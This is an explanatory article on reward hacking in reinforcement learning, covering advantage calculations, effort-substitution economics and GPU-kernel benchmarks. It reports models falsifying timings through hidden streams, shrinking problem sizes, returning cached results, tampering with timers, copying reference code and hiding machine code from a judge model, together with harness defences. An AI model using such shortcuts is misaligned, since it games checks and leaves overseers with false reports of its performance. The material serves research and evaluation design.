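# Reward hacking and effort substitution in AI training under speed or completion rewards

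## How rewards for speed or completion come to favour shortcuts

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high reward without achieving what the designers meant the reward to measure. It usually occurs in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this training to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other work whose results a computer can check. When the reward depends on finishing a task or on speed, there is often an easier way to earn it than doing the work. A model can copy a published solution, recall a memorised answer, or write a program that returns a stored result or falsifies its own timing.

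Economists encountered a version of this problem in workplaces decades earlier. Employees whose pay depends on the countable part of a job tend to neglect the rest. In effort substitution, a worker or a model shifts effort from the unmeasured parts of a task to the measured ones, or replaces the work with something easier that scores the same.

### Proxy rewards and verifiers

Training requires a score for every attempt, and usually only a computer can score attempts fast enough. A computer can seldom measure what designers want directly, so they use a measurable substitute, called a proxy reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a common proxy for helpful conversation, and passed unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) as a common proxy for working code.

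The verifier, which decides whether an attempt earns the reward, can be very simple. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, contrasts the learned judges of earlier training methods with verifiers that are ordinary programs, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also includes checks on an answer's format, and notes that a language model can act as judge where no reference solution exists.

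The Chinese developer DeepSeek used plain verifiers of this kind for its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. A compiler ran the model's competition programs against test cases written in advance. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large training runs. But the rules did not constrain the content of the reasoning, so a correct answer earned the same reward whether the model had derived it or remembered it.

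OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as reward shaping, which means rewarding steps on the way to a goal. Shaping makes a task easier to learn, but it can also change which strategy is best. In this case, circling scored more than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

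### How training amplifies a rare shortcut

Training could strengthen the boat's loop only after the loop had turned up by chance, and rare behaviours are more likely to turn up in large runs. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. A trick that occurs once in 100,000 attempts would appear around fifty times in a run of that size.

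How a reward changes the model depends on the training algorithm. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a group of attempts at the same question. It calculates each attempt's normalised advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely, roughly in proportion to the size of the advantage.

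Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard programming task. Seven are honest but fail, so they score 0, and one copies the answer and scores 1. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the copy gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65 and each honest attempt gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38. The copy's positive advantage is as large as the negative advantages of the seven honest attempts combined. An honest program that fails one test out of fifty gets the same −0.38 as an empty file.

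Mroueh gives the general rule. If a fraction p of attempts succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1−p)). The balance therefore shifts as the shortcut spreads:

| Attempts out of eight that copy and pass | Advantage of each copy | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

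Early on, training mostly pulls the model towards copying. Later it mostly pushes the model away from whatever honest attempts remain.

Some of this comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the effect a "question-level difficulty bias", and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that a small improvement on a task with success rate p gets weight 1/√(p(1−p)). The weight is 2 for a task that the model solves half the time and 3.02 for one that it solves one time in eight. Dr. GRPO, a variant that the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes, leaves out the division, which removes the extra weight on very hard and very easy tasks. The copy in the example then gets +0.875 and each honest failure −0.125, so the copy still counts seven times as much as any honest attempt.

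Speed rewards add a complication, because a false measurement can be enormous. Suppose the reward is the speedup, the reference program's run time divided by the new program's. Seven programs achieve genuine speedups of 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.6. Among themselves, the best would get an advantage of +1.5 and the worst −1.5, which would clearly show which optimisations help. If an eighth program falsifies its timing and records a speedup of 100, it gets +2.65, while the best of the seven falls to −0.37 and the worst to −0.39. Training then favours the false timing and gets almost no information about which of the other programs was better.

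Mroueh also calculates the success rate after repeated rounds of training, assuming each round finds the best possible model under a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. Starting from a success rate of one in eight, with β at 1, the formula gives 75 percent after one round and settles near 51 percent. With β at 0.5 it settles near 100 percent, and DeepSeek used 0.001. Real training takes small steps and may stop well short of these limits. More important for shortcuts, every output that earns the reward becomes more likely by the same factor, so the mix among successful outputs stays as it was at the start. If nine in ten of the starting model's successes are copies, the same share of the trained model's successes will be copies, and there will be many more of them.

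If all eight attempts at a task score the same, the task contributes nothing to the update. In the runs that *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports, also with groups of eight, prompts in a hard class contributed to 2.14 steps per run on average, against 5.26 for easy ones. If one attempt succeeds by copying and the other seven fail, a task that would otherwise have contributed nothing can teach the model to copy. But an update based on a single success is noisy, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows formally, because there is no other success to average out its peculiarities.

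The habit also has to carry over from one task to the next, and whether it does cannot be calculated from the rewards alone. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning on these problems produced less hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained do not readily generalise a tendency to hack from one problem to another. When they instead taught exploits directly from examples, models of the GPT-OSS family generalised the tendency much more readily. Whether the same rewards produce a habit of cheating may therefore depend on the starting model.

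### Effort substitution, from teachers to models

Once a shortcut earns more reward, training makes it more common. Why shortcuts so often earn more is an older question, and the standard treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They consider a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it and divides attention among several tasks. Their leading case is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop fostering curiosity, creative thinking and written expression and teach the basic skills on the test instead.

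Both can be right, depending on how the two kinds of teaching interact. They are substitutes if effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. For a teacher who is indifferent to risk and still does some of both, the best pay rate for measured results is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the school of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how fast effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast effort on the unmeasured task raises its own marginal cost. If both benefits are 1 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best pay rate is 0.5. With the same benefits, if the tasks are perfect substitutes, the ratio is 1 and the school should pay nothing for test scores. If they are complements with a ratio of −0.5, it should pay 1.5, because rewarding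 the measured task also increases effort on the unmeasured one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition formalizes the extreme case, in which a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the care that goes into it. Without any care, the job is worthless. If the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor will attend only to punctuality. A fixed wage is therefore best, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. The argument assumes that contractors will willingly do a certain amount of work and follow instructions about how to divide it.

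Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the fixed wage, because a reward that is the same for every attempt gives each attempt an advantage of zero and so does not change the model. Another of the paper's remedies does carry over. An employer who cannot measure performance well can restrict what else the employee may do, as offices do when they limit personal phone calls. Similarly, a harness, the software that runs a model's attempts, can block access to a published solution.

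Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this literature to AI. They argue that a reward function resembles an incomplete contract, which does not specify what should happen in every circumstance. Designers cannot think of everything, and they do not know how to put some of what they care about into a reward. A person hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase that is not mentioned in the contract, because law and custom fill the gap, but a robot rewarded for moving boxes has no law or custom to guide it. Drawing on Holmstrom and Milgrom, they argue that if cooperation with other drivers is hard to reward, a designer may do better to reward a self-driving car less for speed than is technically possible. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework, which is fair because their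 paper does not estimate how much a given reward will distort behaviour.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, supply a formal model. A system's output has N qualities, and the designer values each with a weight wᵢ. The evaluation covers the first K of them, with reward weights rᵢ. These are the measured qualities; the others are unmeasured. The system has a fixed effort budget B to divide, which for a language model means computation. Each quality rises with the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns, and does not depend on effort spent elsewhere. The system then behaves as if it gave each quality the following weight:

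- measured: λrᵢ + (1−λ)wᵢ
- unmeasured: (1−λ)wᵢ

The weight on the evaluation signal is λ, a number between 0 and 1. A system with λ near 1 works almost entirely for the score, while one with λ near 0 has adopted the designer's own priorities. In principle, one could estimate λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

Under Proposition 1, if λ is strictly between 0 and 1 and K is smaller than N, the system's division of effort differs from the designer's ideal one and gives the designer less total value. No unmeasured quality gets more effort than it would under the ideal division, and each gets less if both divisions give every quality some effort. In the proof, the ratio of the system's weight to the designer's is 1−λ for unmeasured qualities and always higher for measured ones, so with a fixed budget, effort shifts towards what the evaluation covers.

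Suppose a system divides 100 units of effort between two equally valued qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the reward measures only the first, with a weight of 1. The ideal division is 50/50. With λ at 0.8, the system gives the measured quality a weight of 1 and the unmeasured one 0.2, so it divides its effort about 96/4. The measured quality, and therefore the score, rises by nearly 40 percent, from 7.07 to 9.81, but total value falls from 14.14 to 11.77.

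### Testing the claim that distortion is inevitable

Wang and Huang present their result as proof that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium rather than a bug that better engineering could remove. Given the assumptions, the proof works. How much it establishes about real training is another matter, beginning with the size of the loss. The same example with other values of λ gives very different answers:

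| λ | Effort, measured / unmeasured | Measured quality | Unmeasured quality | Total value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideal) | 50 / 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | none |
| 0.2 | 61 / 39 | 7.81 | 6.25 | 14.06 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 80 / 20 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 | 5.1% |
| 0.8 | 96 / 4 | 9.81 | 1.96 | 11.77 | 16.8% |
| 0.95 | 99.8 / 0.2 | 9.99 | 0.50 | 10.49 | 25.8% |

Proposition 1 holds in every row with λ above 0. A developer could ignore the distortion when λ is 0.2, but it would be a serious problem at 0.95. Wang and Huang report no measured λ for any model and leave empirical tests to future work.

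The proof also assumes that the score depends on some qualities and not at all on the rest. Wang and Huang justify this by saying that any evaluation compresses many qualities into fewer numbers, and they answer the objection that one overall score could cover everything by counting a single number as a single dimension of feedback. However, a score can compress qualities without distorting effort if it responds to each quality in proportion to its value. If a single score equalled the sum of the two qualities, for example, the system's weights would match the designer's and effort would stay at 50/50. An exact match is unlikely for any real test suite, so it is reasonable to expect some distortion, but this is a weaker claim than a theorem about every finite evaluation.

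Work on an unmeasured quality often affects the measured one as well. A programmer who works to understand a bug, for example, will usually pass more tests. If every unit of the unmeasured quality in the example also raises the measured one by half a unit, with λ at 0.8, the system spends 33 units of effort on the unmeasured quality instead of 4, and the loss against the new ideal falls from 17 to 7 percent. This is consistent with Wang and Huang's concession that correlated qualities reduce the distortion without removing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point from the employer's side in their discussion of complementary tasks.

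Improving the unmeasured quality can also reduce the measured one, and with speed rewards it frequently will. A program that checks its inputs and handles unusual cases tends to run slower than one that does neither. In the example, if each unit of the unmeasured quality takes away 0.3 units of the measured one, the unmeasured quality's effective weight drops below zero and the system puts none of its budget into it, though the designer would still want about a third to go there. So rewarding raw speed differs considerably from rewarding success on thorough tests, even if both leave something unmeasured.

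An earlier result supports a cautious reading of "inevitable". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy unhackable if a gain in the proxy can never come with a loss in the true reward. Across all possible behaviours, including random mixtures of actions, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. For any finite set of behaviours, though, there are always unhackable pairs in which neither reward is constant. Hackability across all behaviours means that some change in behaviour would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but it doesn't mean that training will lead to that change.

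Wang and Huang also argue that adding tools makes a system harder to evaluate fully. Each tool adds a quality to check, whether the system used it correctly, and pairs of tools add more. If half of all pairs interact, ten tools add at least 33 qualities and twenty add at least 115, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share. The trend is plausible for coding agents, which search, edit and run programs in long sequences. But many of the interactions may hardly matter, so the share of value covered may fall less than the share of qualities.

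The model also leaves out the crudest shortcuts. It assumes that a measured quality improves only through effort, so the 9.81 in the example is a real gain. Someone who copies an answer or falsifies a timing raises the score without improving the quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom report a case of each kind from teaching. Critics of test-based pay feared that teachers would drill the tested skills, which would at least have improved those skills. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, instead gave students the answers to the statewide tests to raise her own performance rating. A model of how people divide honest effort gives at best a lower bound on the harm from behaviour like hers.

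### Work a model cannot do and work it need not do

A shortcut may replace work the model cannot do or work it could have done. The two cases look alike in a reward log, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

A model that cannot do the task would produce a group like the eight above, with seven honest failures and one copy. Its honest work never earns a reward, so training can reinforce only the copy. Other things being equal, weak models should therefore learn to copy sooner than strong ones.

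Now suppose the model can solve the task half of the time. In four attempts it copies, and all four pass. In the other four it does the work, and two pass. Six of the eight attempts score 1, which gives each passing attempt an advantage of +0.58 and each failing one −1.73. The copies average +0.58 and the honest attempts −0.58, so training still moves the model towards copying, because copying is more reliable. If honest work passed every time, all eight attempts would score the same and training would no longer favour copying. Adding a speed reward or a length penalty (a deduction for using more tokens) would make training favour it again, since even a model that never fails can then gain by copying, which is quicker.

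The boat is an extreme case in this second group. Even perfect racing would not have helped, because the loop earned more reward than finishing the course could.

Once the copying shortcut is blocked, whether a model learns the task depends on how often it can solve it honestly. If it succeeds on half its attempts, successes get an advantage of +1 and failures get −1, which is about as good a training signal as GRPO can provide. If it cannot solve the task, it scores 0 on all eight attempts and learns nothing, so it needs easier tasks or better preparation first. Group size also matters. A model that succeeds honestly once in a thousand attempts can do the task in some sense, but fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight would contain a success, so training would treat it almost the same as a model that cannot do the task.

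Little evidence bears directly on the distinction. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, a researcher who tests agents for exploits, which found that models that do not hack on standard tasks may do so on harder variants. This fits the idea that models turn to shortcuts when honest work fails, but it does not isolate the cause, because a harder variant also makes honest work slower and less reliable for a model that could still manage it. A cleaner test would remove the shortcut, give the same model the same task many times, and count how often it succeeds.

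## GPU programs trained for speed: false timings and reused results

Graphics processors (GPUs) perform thousands of simple calculations at once. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Neural networks run the same kinds of kernel repeatedly, so a faster kernel makes them cheaper to train and use, and engineers can spend weeks or months tuning one. Kernels also look ideal for reinforcement learning because a computer can easily time them.

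### How KernelBench tests and times a program

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks that measure how well language models write GPU kernels. Each task supplies a reference program in PyTorch, a standard neural network library, and the model must write a faster replacement that produces the same output. A hundred tasks consist of a single operation, a hundred of several operations in sequence, and fifty of an entire network. The model may use any method. A common one is fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel so that intermediate results do not have to be written to memory and read back.

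The harness checks correctness by running both programs on five randomly generated inputs and comparing the outputs. It allows small differences because correct programs can round numbers differently. The default tolerance is 0.01, according to *The FM Agent* (2025), which tightened it to 0.0001 when using some of the tasks to test a kernel-writing system. The harness then times both programs over repeated runs and calculates the speedup.

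Genuine speedups were rare when the benchmark appeared in February 2025. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best models Ouyang and colleagues tested, wrote programs faster than the reference for 12 percent of single operations, 36 percent of sequences and 2 percent of entire networks.

### How CUDA-L1 turns speedup into reward

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model that would do better. (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs.) They first trained the model in two stages to write programs that run and give correct results, after which it passed the correctness check on 247 of the 250 tasks. The third stage was reinforcement learning with the speedup as the reward. A program that failed the check scored 0, a copy of the reference would score about 1, and faster programs scored higher, with no upper limit.

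The scores determined the model's updates through GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. They also appeared in the prompt, which showed the model two earlier programs with their speedups and asked it to work out why one was faster and then write a better one. The procedure for choosing these examples favoured high scores. It sorted past programs into bands by speedup and drew a band with a probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the band's average speedup and τ is a constant. With τ at 1, a band averaging 5 would be about 33 times as likely to supply an example as a band averaging 1.5. A program with a falsified timing could therefore earn a large reward and also serve as an example for later attempts.

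To make their timings reliable, Li and colleagues gave each test its own GPU, ran the reference and the new program in random order, and repeated the comparison for 30 minutes. They divided the measurements into seven groups, discarded the result if the groups disagreed too much, and otherwise used the median of the group averages. If a speedup was more than threefold or more than twice the previous best, they measured it again on another GPU and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10 percent.

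All of this protects against random error. But a program that produces a false timing does so on every run, so its readings agree closely, and a second GPU of the same type gives similar ones.

### The three shortcuts

The most damaging shortcut used streams, which are queues of work on a GPU. A GPU runs the items in each stream in order, but it can work on several streams at once. KernelBench's code put a time stamp in the main stream, called the program, put a second time stamp in the main stream, and only then waited for the GPU to finish everything. Some of CUDA-L1's programs put their calculations in extra streams. This left the main stream nearly empty, so the GPU reached the second time stamp while the calculations were still running.

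Suppose the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the new program also takes 2, but needs only 0.1 to hand its work to a second stream. The harness records only the 0.1 milliseconds and reports a speedup of 20. The program can still pass the correctness check because its work has finished by the time the harness compares the output. Li and colleagues tested correctness on 1,000 random inputs instead of KernelBench's five, but adding inputs can't reveal a false timing when the program's answers are correct.

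Other programs shrank the problem by lowering values that each KernelBench task fixes, such as the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) and the matrix dimensions. Multiplying two square matrices takes work proportional to the cube of their width, so halving the width removes seven-eighths of it. These programs do finish sooner, but they solve an easier problem. Their output can match the reference only if the reference also runs at the smaller size, so the shortcut presumably worked because the harness used the sizes in the submitted code.

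The third shortcut was to store results and reuse them. DeepReinforce's own post about the project, *CUDA-L1* (2025), gives an example. The program looks up the memory address of its input in a table and, if the address is there, returns the stored output without calculating anything. In a timing test that reuses one input, the program does the calculation only once, and every later run takes almost no time. *The FM Agent* raised the number of timed runs from 10 to 128, which steadies a noisy average but would not prevent this shortcut.

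An address only identifies a place in memory, though. If the harness puts a new random input at an old address, the program returns the answer to the previous input, which should fail the correctness check. Li and colleagues report that it sometimes passed, possibly because some KernelBench tasks gave nearly the same output for every input. *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark by the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports that the evaluation organisation METR had excluded 43 tasks for faults of this sort. One faulty pattern applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, and then averaged the fractions. For a list of 1,000 numbers the average is always 0.001, so a stored answer is correct for any input, and a program that returned zero would be within the tolerance of 0.01.

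Li and colleagues discovered the shortcuts only after training had begun. They added prompt instructions that forbade storing results and changing the sizes. According to DeepReinforce's post, instructions were not enough to close the timing loophole, and the team had to change the timing code.

### How false timings changed the results

DeepReinforce reports that 82 of 250 programs (32.8 percent) used the timing loophole, and that the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. KernelBench has 250 tasks, so the count seems to cover one selected program per task. The share among all attempts during training may have been higher or lower.

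A minority this large is enough to make the mean speedup useless. Suppose 32.8 percent of programs show a false speedup of 50 and the rest a real one of 1.5. The mean is 0.328 × 50 + 0.672 × 1.5, or about 17.4, though no program is really more than 1.5 times as fast as its reference. The median stays at 1.5 until false readings make up half of the total.

The published figures follow this pattern. The corrected figures below come from the team's post and the ninth version of the paper, which records its acceptance at ICLR 2026. The uncorrected figures are results from before Li and colleagues reported the timing loophole. Both sets are for an A100, the type of GPU on which they trained the model.

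| Result on 250 tasks | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speedup | 17.7 | 3.12 |
| Upper quartile | 7.08 | 2.25 |
| Median | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| Lower quartile | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Largest speedup | 449 | 120 |
| Programs passing the correctness check | 249 | 249 |

The mean fell by more than four-fifths, but the median fell by only about a fifth. The upper quartile also fell sharply, as expected if the third of programs with false timings had mostly ranked at the top. The number of programs that passed the correctness check did not change. The table may not exactly isolate the loophole's effect, because training with a corrected timer can also change the programs the model writes.

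Even the corrected mean depends heavily on a few tasks. The largest remaining speedup, 120 times, comes from a program that skips the computation if a setting called min_value is zero. This is legitimate if the setting makes the output zero whatever the input, but it is little evidence of skill in writing kernels. The mean speedup over the other 249 tasks is 2.65. The measured speedup also depends on the reference program. When the team compared its programs with versions that used CUDA Graphs, a way of launching many kernels with a single command, the median speedup was 1.20 and more than a quarter of the programs were slower.

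### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

A few months before CUDA-L1, the Tokyo company Sakana AI had to withdraw speed claims for similar reasons. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models wrote kernels and an evolutionary search kept the fastest for further improvement. It claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations. Programmers outside the company tried the published kernels within a day or so, and one reported that a kernel listed as about 150 times faster than the reference was about three times slower.

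Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let programs avoid the correctness check in some cases. It apologised, made the harness stricter and promised to revise its paper. The list of known shortcuts in KernelBench v0.1 includes another memory exploit. The harness reads the new program's output from memory where the reference program has just left the correct answer, so a program that does nothing appears correct and extremely fast.

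Sakana's system found its exploit by search, without training the model's weights on a speed reward. Any process that generates many programs and keeps those with the fastest measured times will tend to keep ones with false timings.

### Defences in the harness

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia found a wider range of shortcuts when they built *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of 235 tasks from current AI models. They had coding agents work on every task to produce strong programs for comparison. The harness and a judge model together flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of the total. Of these, 259 calculated in a less precise number format than the task specified and converted the result back. Another 134 tampered with the timing software, for example by replacing the function that reports elapsed time. A further 100 hid work on other streams, and 67 returned stored results. The 14.5 percent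 is not comparable with CUDA-L1's 32.8 percent, because it covers all submissions and more kinds of shortcut, and because these agents were not being trained.

A timing harness can include hidden work in its measurement by waiting for that work to finish. In the corrected CUDA-L1 timing code, the main stream waits for the program's other streams before it records the second time stamp. This works only if the harness accounts for every stream, and some of the agents in Nvidia's project sent work to background threads on the CPU instead. Lin and colleagues therefore count the active threads, force the GPU to finish all pending work, and forbid additional streams. The ban also excludes legitimate programs that use several streams, which they accept because kernels for large language models usually gain little from extra streams.

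Fresh random inputs catch programs that calculate correctly once and then stop calculating. In the timed runs, SOL-ExecBench also copies the input before each run and moves it by 256 bytes, so a program that looks up stored results by input address never finds a match. But the copy contains the same numbers, and a program that matches inputs by content could still return a stored result. To catch this, Lin and colleagues rely on the judge model, which reads the source code before the program runs. Some agents also tried to evade this review by embedding ready-made machine code in their submissions as encoded text.

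DeepReinforce used DeepSeek-R1 as a judge model to check CUDA-L1's programs during training and reports a detection accuracy of over 60 percent. If that means it caught six shortcuts in ten, it would have missed 33 of 82. The team also limited the reward for an undetected shortcut. It subtracted a running average from each speedup, divided by a running standard deviation, and capped the result at 1.5. If recent honest speedups ranged from 1.0 to 1.6, with a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a false speedup of 100 would get about 490 without the cap. With the cap, the false program is still rewarded, but it gets 1.5, the same as the best honest one, and doesn't swamp the differences between honest programs.

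Before every timed run, SOL-ExecBench also clears the GPU's L2 cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Without this step, a program could read its input from the cache in later runs and would look faster than it is in ordinary use. Lin and colleagues list cache clearing among their defences against reused results, but it does not erase results that a program has saved in the GPU's main memory.

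SOL-ExecBench runs each submission in its own process so that one program cannot leave anything behind that affects the next. To detect tampering with the timer, it checks before and after each run that the critical functions are still at their original memory addresses. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts the timer itself in a separate process, where the submitted program cannot reach it.

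The benchmark by Huang and colleagues has 31 tasks from real changes to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two systems that run language models for users. The new kernel replaces the old one inside the full system, and a separate client then sends requests and measures how long the first token and each later token take to arrive. Huang and colleagues argue from this design that work on a hidden stream either delays the response, and so is included in the timing, or leaves the output wrong. They also argue that stored results are unlikely to pass, because the next operation uses each output immediately and the inputs keep changing. They do not measure how often models try to cheat.

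Testing in a real application can also expose small losses of precision. One kernel passed all its unit tests but added numbers in a different order and rounded them at a different point from the original. The errors built up over dozens of layers and thousands of generated tokens, lowering the language model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An error tolerance set for the kernel alone could hardly have caught this, because the acceptable error depends on the system around it.

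As a training reward, however, the speed of a whole application is a weak signal. If a kernel accounts for 5 percent of the response time, making it 20 percent faster shortens the response by only 0.8 percent, while Huang and colleagues' measurements varied by about 1 percent between runs. Genuine improvements would often be hard to distinguish from noise. A developer might do better to train on individual kernels with a strict harness and use the full application to check the final programs.

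### The physical-limit check

A different kind of check ignores how a program works and asks whether its reported time is possible. The Stanford lab works through an example with two 4096 by 4096 matrices in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Each of the 4096² entries in the result needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the product takes

2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion operations

Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. According to Nvidia's specification sheet, an H100 SXM5 GPU can perform at most about 990 trillion BF16 operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least about 0.14 milliseconds. The chip also has to read two matrices from memory and write a third, about 100 million bytes in all, which takes at least 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. It can move data while it computes, so the minimum for the whole calculation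 is the longer time, 0.14 milliseconds. If a program is supposed to carry out this full calculation in BF16 and the timer shows 0.1 milliseconds, the reading must be false.

The check requires no knowledge of the shortcut, so it can expose methods nobody has anticipated. It also works better on longer tasks. KernelBench v0.1 enlarged many problems because kernel launch time had dominated the measurements. The runtime of ReLU, a simple operation, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. If handing the work to a hidden stream took 0.01 milliseconds, the apparent speedup would have been a believable 1.3 times on the old version and about 700 times on the new one.

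SOL-ExecBench builds the limit into its score. A program that matches the comparison program gets 0.5 and one that reaches the physical limit gets 1, with this formula in between:

S = 1 / (1 + (T − T_min) / (T_base − T_min))

T is the program's time, T_min the physical limit and T_base the time of the comparison program. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the comparison program takes 100, a program that takes 75 scores 0.67. A false reading can raise that score by at most 0.33, so a minority of false timings cannot raise the average as they did for CUDA-L1.

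The check misses any false reading that stays above the limit. If the reference for the matrix product took 1 millisecond, a program could claim a speedup of up to about sevenfold without reporting an impossible time. Real programs seldom come close to the limit, so a moderate exaggeration, such as reporting 0.2 milliseconds for work that took 0.3, looks like the result of ordinary good engineering. Shortcuts that actually save time, such as solving a smaller problem, may also produce times above the limit.

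A minimum running time calculated from the reference program's method can also rule out honest work. In one KernelBench task, the reference multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by a full matrix, treating both as full. CUDA-L1's program instead multiplied each row of the second matrix by one number, and it ran 64 times faster. For matrices of width 4096, this takes about 17 million multiplications instead of 137 billion operations. In BF16 on an H100, most of the running time would then go to reading and writing the data, which would take about 0.02 milliseconds, a seventh of the calculated minimum. Enforcing that minimum would have rejected one of the best results of the training. Nvidia's tool for calculating limits uses only the shapes of the data, so it too can miss savings that depend on the values. Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit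 as a reason to inspect both the program and the limit.

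## GPU programs trained for speed: copied reference code and half-done optimisation

Even with a correct timer, a model can earn a speed reward without writing a kernel. The PyTorch operations in KernelBench's reference programs already run on well-tuned kernels. A submission that calls those operations again gives the right answers at about the reference's speed.

### Copying during the training of Kevin

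Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a language model to write CUDA kernels on 180 KernelBench tasks, half of them single operations and half sequences of operations. For each task the model produced 16 series of four attempts. After each attempt it saw the error message or the measured speedup and could revise its program. An incorrect program scored 0, and a correct one scored

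S = 0.3 + speedup

The reward for an attempt also included the scores of later attempts in the same series, multiplied by 0.4 for each turn of delay. A failed draft that led directly to a program scoring 1.5 therefore earned 0.6.

In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the team often saw it rely on PyTorch for the computation, in three ways. Sometimes it copied the reference code. Sometimes it wrote a faulty CUDA kernel inside a try-except block, which handles errors in Python, and called PyTorch when the kernel failed. It also wrote a class containing CUDA code, then defined a second class with the same name that inherited all its behaviour from the reference. Python uses the later definition, so the CUDA code never ran.

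Baronio and colleagues attribute the copying to the difficulty of the task. When a model's own kernels fail, copies of the reference code are probably the only attempts that earn a reward, so training reinforces them. The 7B model failed to learn the task.

The scoring formula suggests that a better model would also gain from copying the reference code. A copy runs at the reference's speed and scores 1.3, while a correct handwritten kernel at half that speed scores 0.8. In tests of the final model, 46 percent of its series contained a correct kernel, and the average speedup was 0.40 with failed series counted as zero. The successful series therefore averaged about 0.87, for a score of 1.17, so even after training the model's typical correct kernel would have scored lower than a copy. To score higher with its own kernels, a model would have to beat PyTorch regularly, which is much harder than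 writing a correct program.

The team responded by switching to QwQ-32B, a stronger model. Before training, 11 percent of its series already contained a correct kernel, so it could earn rewards without cheating from the start. The team also gave a score of 0 to any program that contained PyTorch's neural network operations or the Python keywords "try", "except" or "pass".

The stronger model learned the task but still took a partial shortcut. When a task combined several operations in sequence, it wrote kernels for simple steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It left PyTorch to do the convolution, a more demanding computation that combines neighbouring values throughout an image or other array. A stricter check then gave a score of 0 to any program that used PyTorch's functional operators. With these measures, the share of test tasks with at least one correct kernel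 in 16 series rose from 56 to 82 percent, and the mean of the best speedups rose from 0.53 to 1.10. Baronio and colleagues don't report how many programs were copied, so their results don't show how much each change reduced copying.

Changing the reward formula produced other substitutions. When the team rewarded programs for compiling or running, the model produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers. When they raised the bonus for correctness from 0.3 to 1, it focused on correct kernels and explored fewer ways to make them fast.

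### Six kinds of fake kernel

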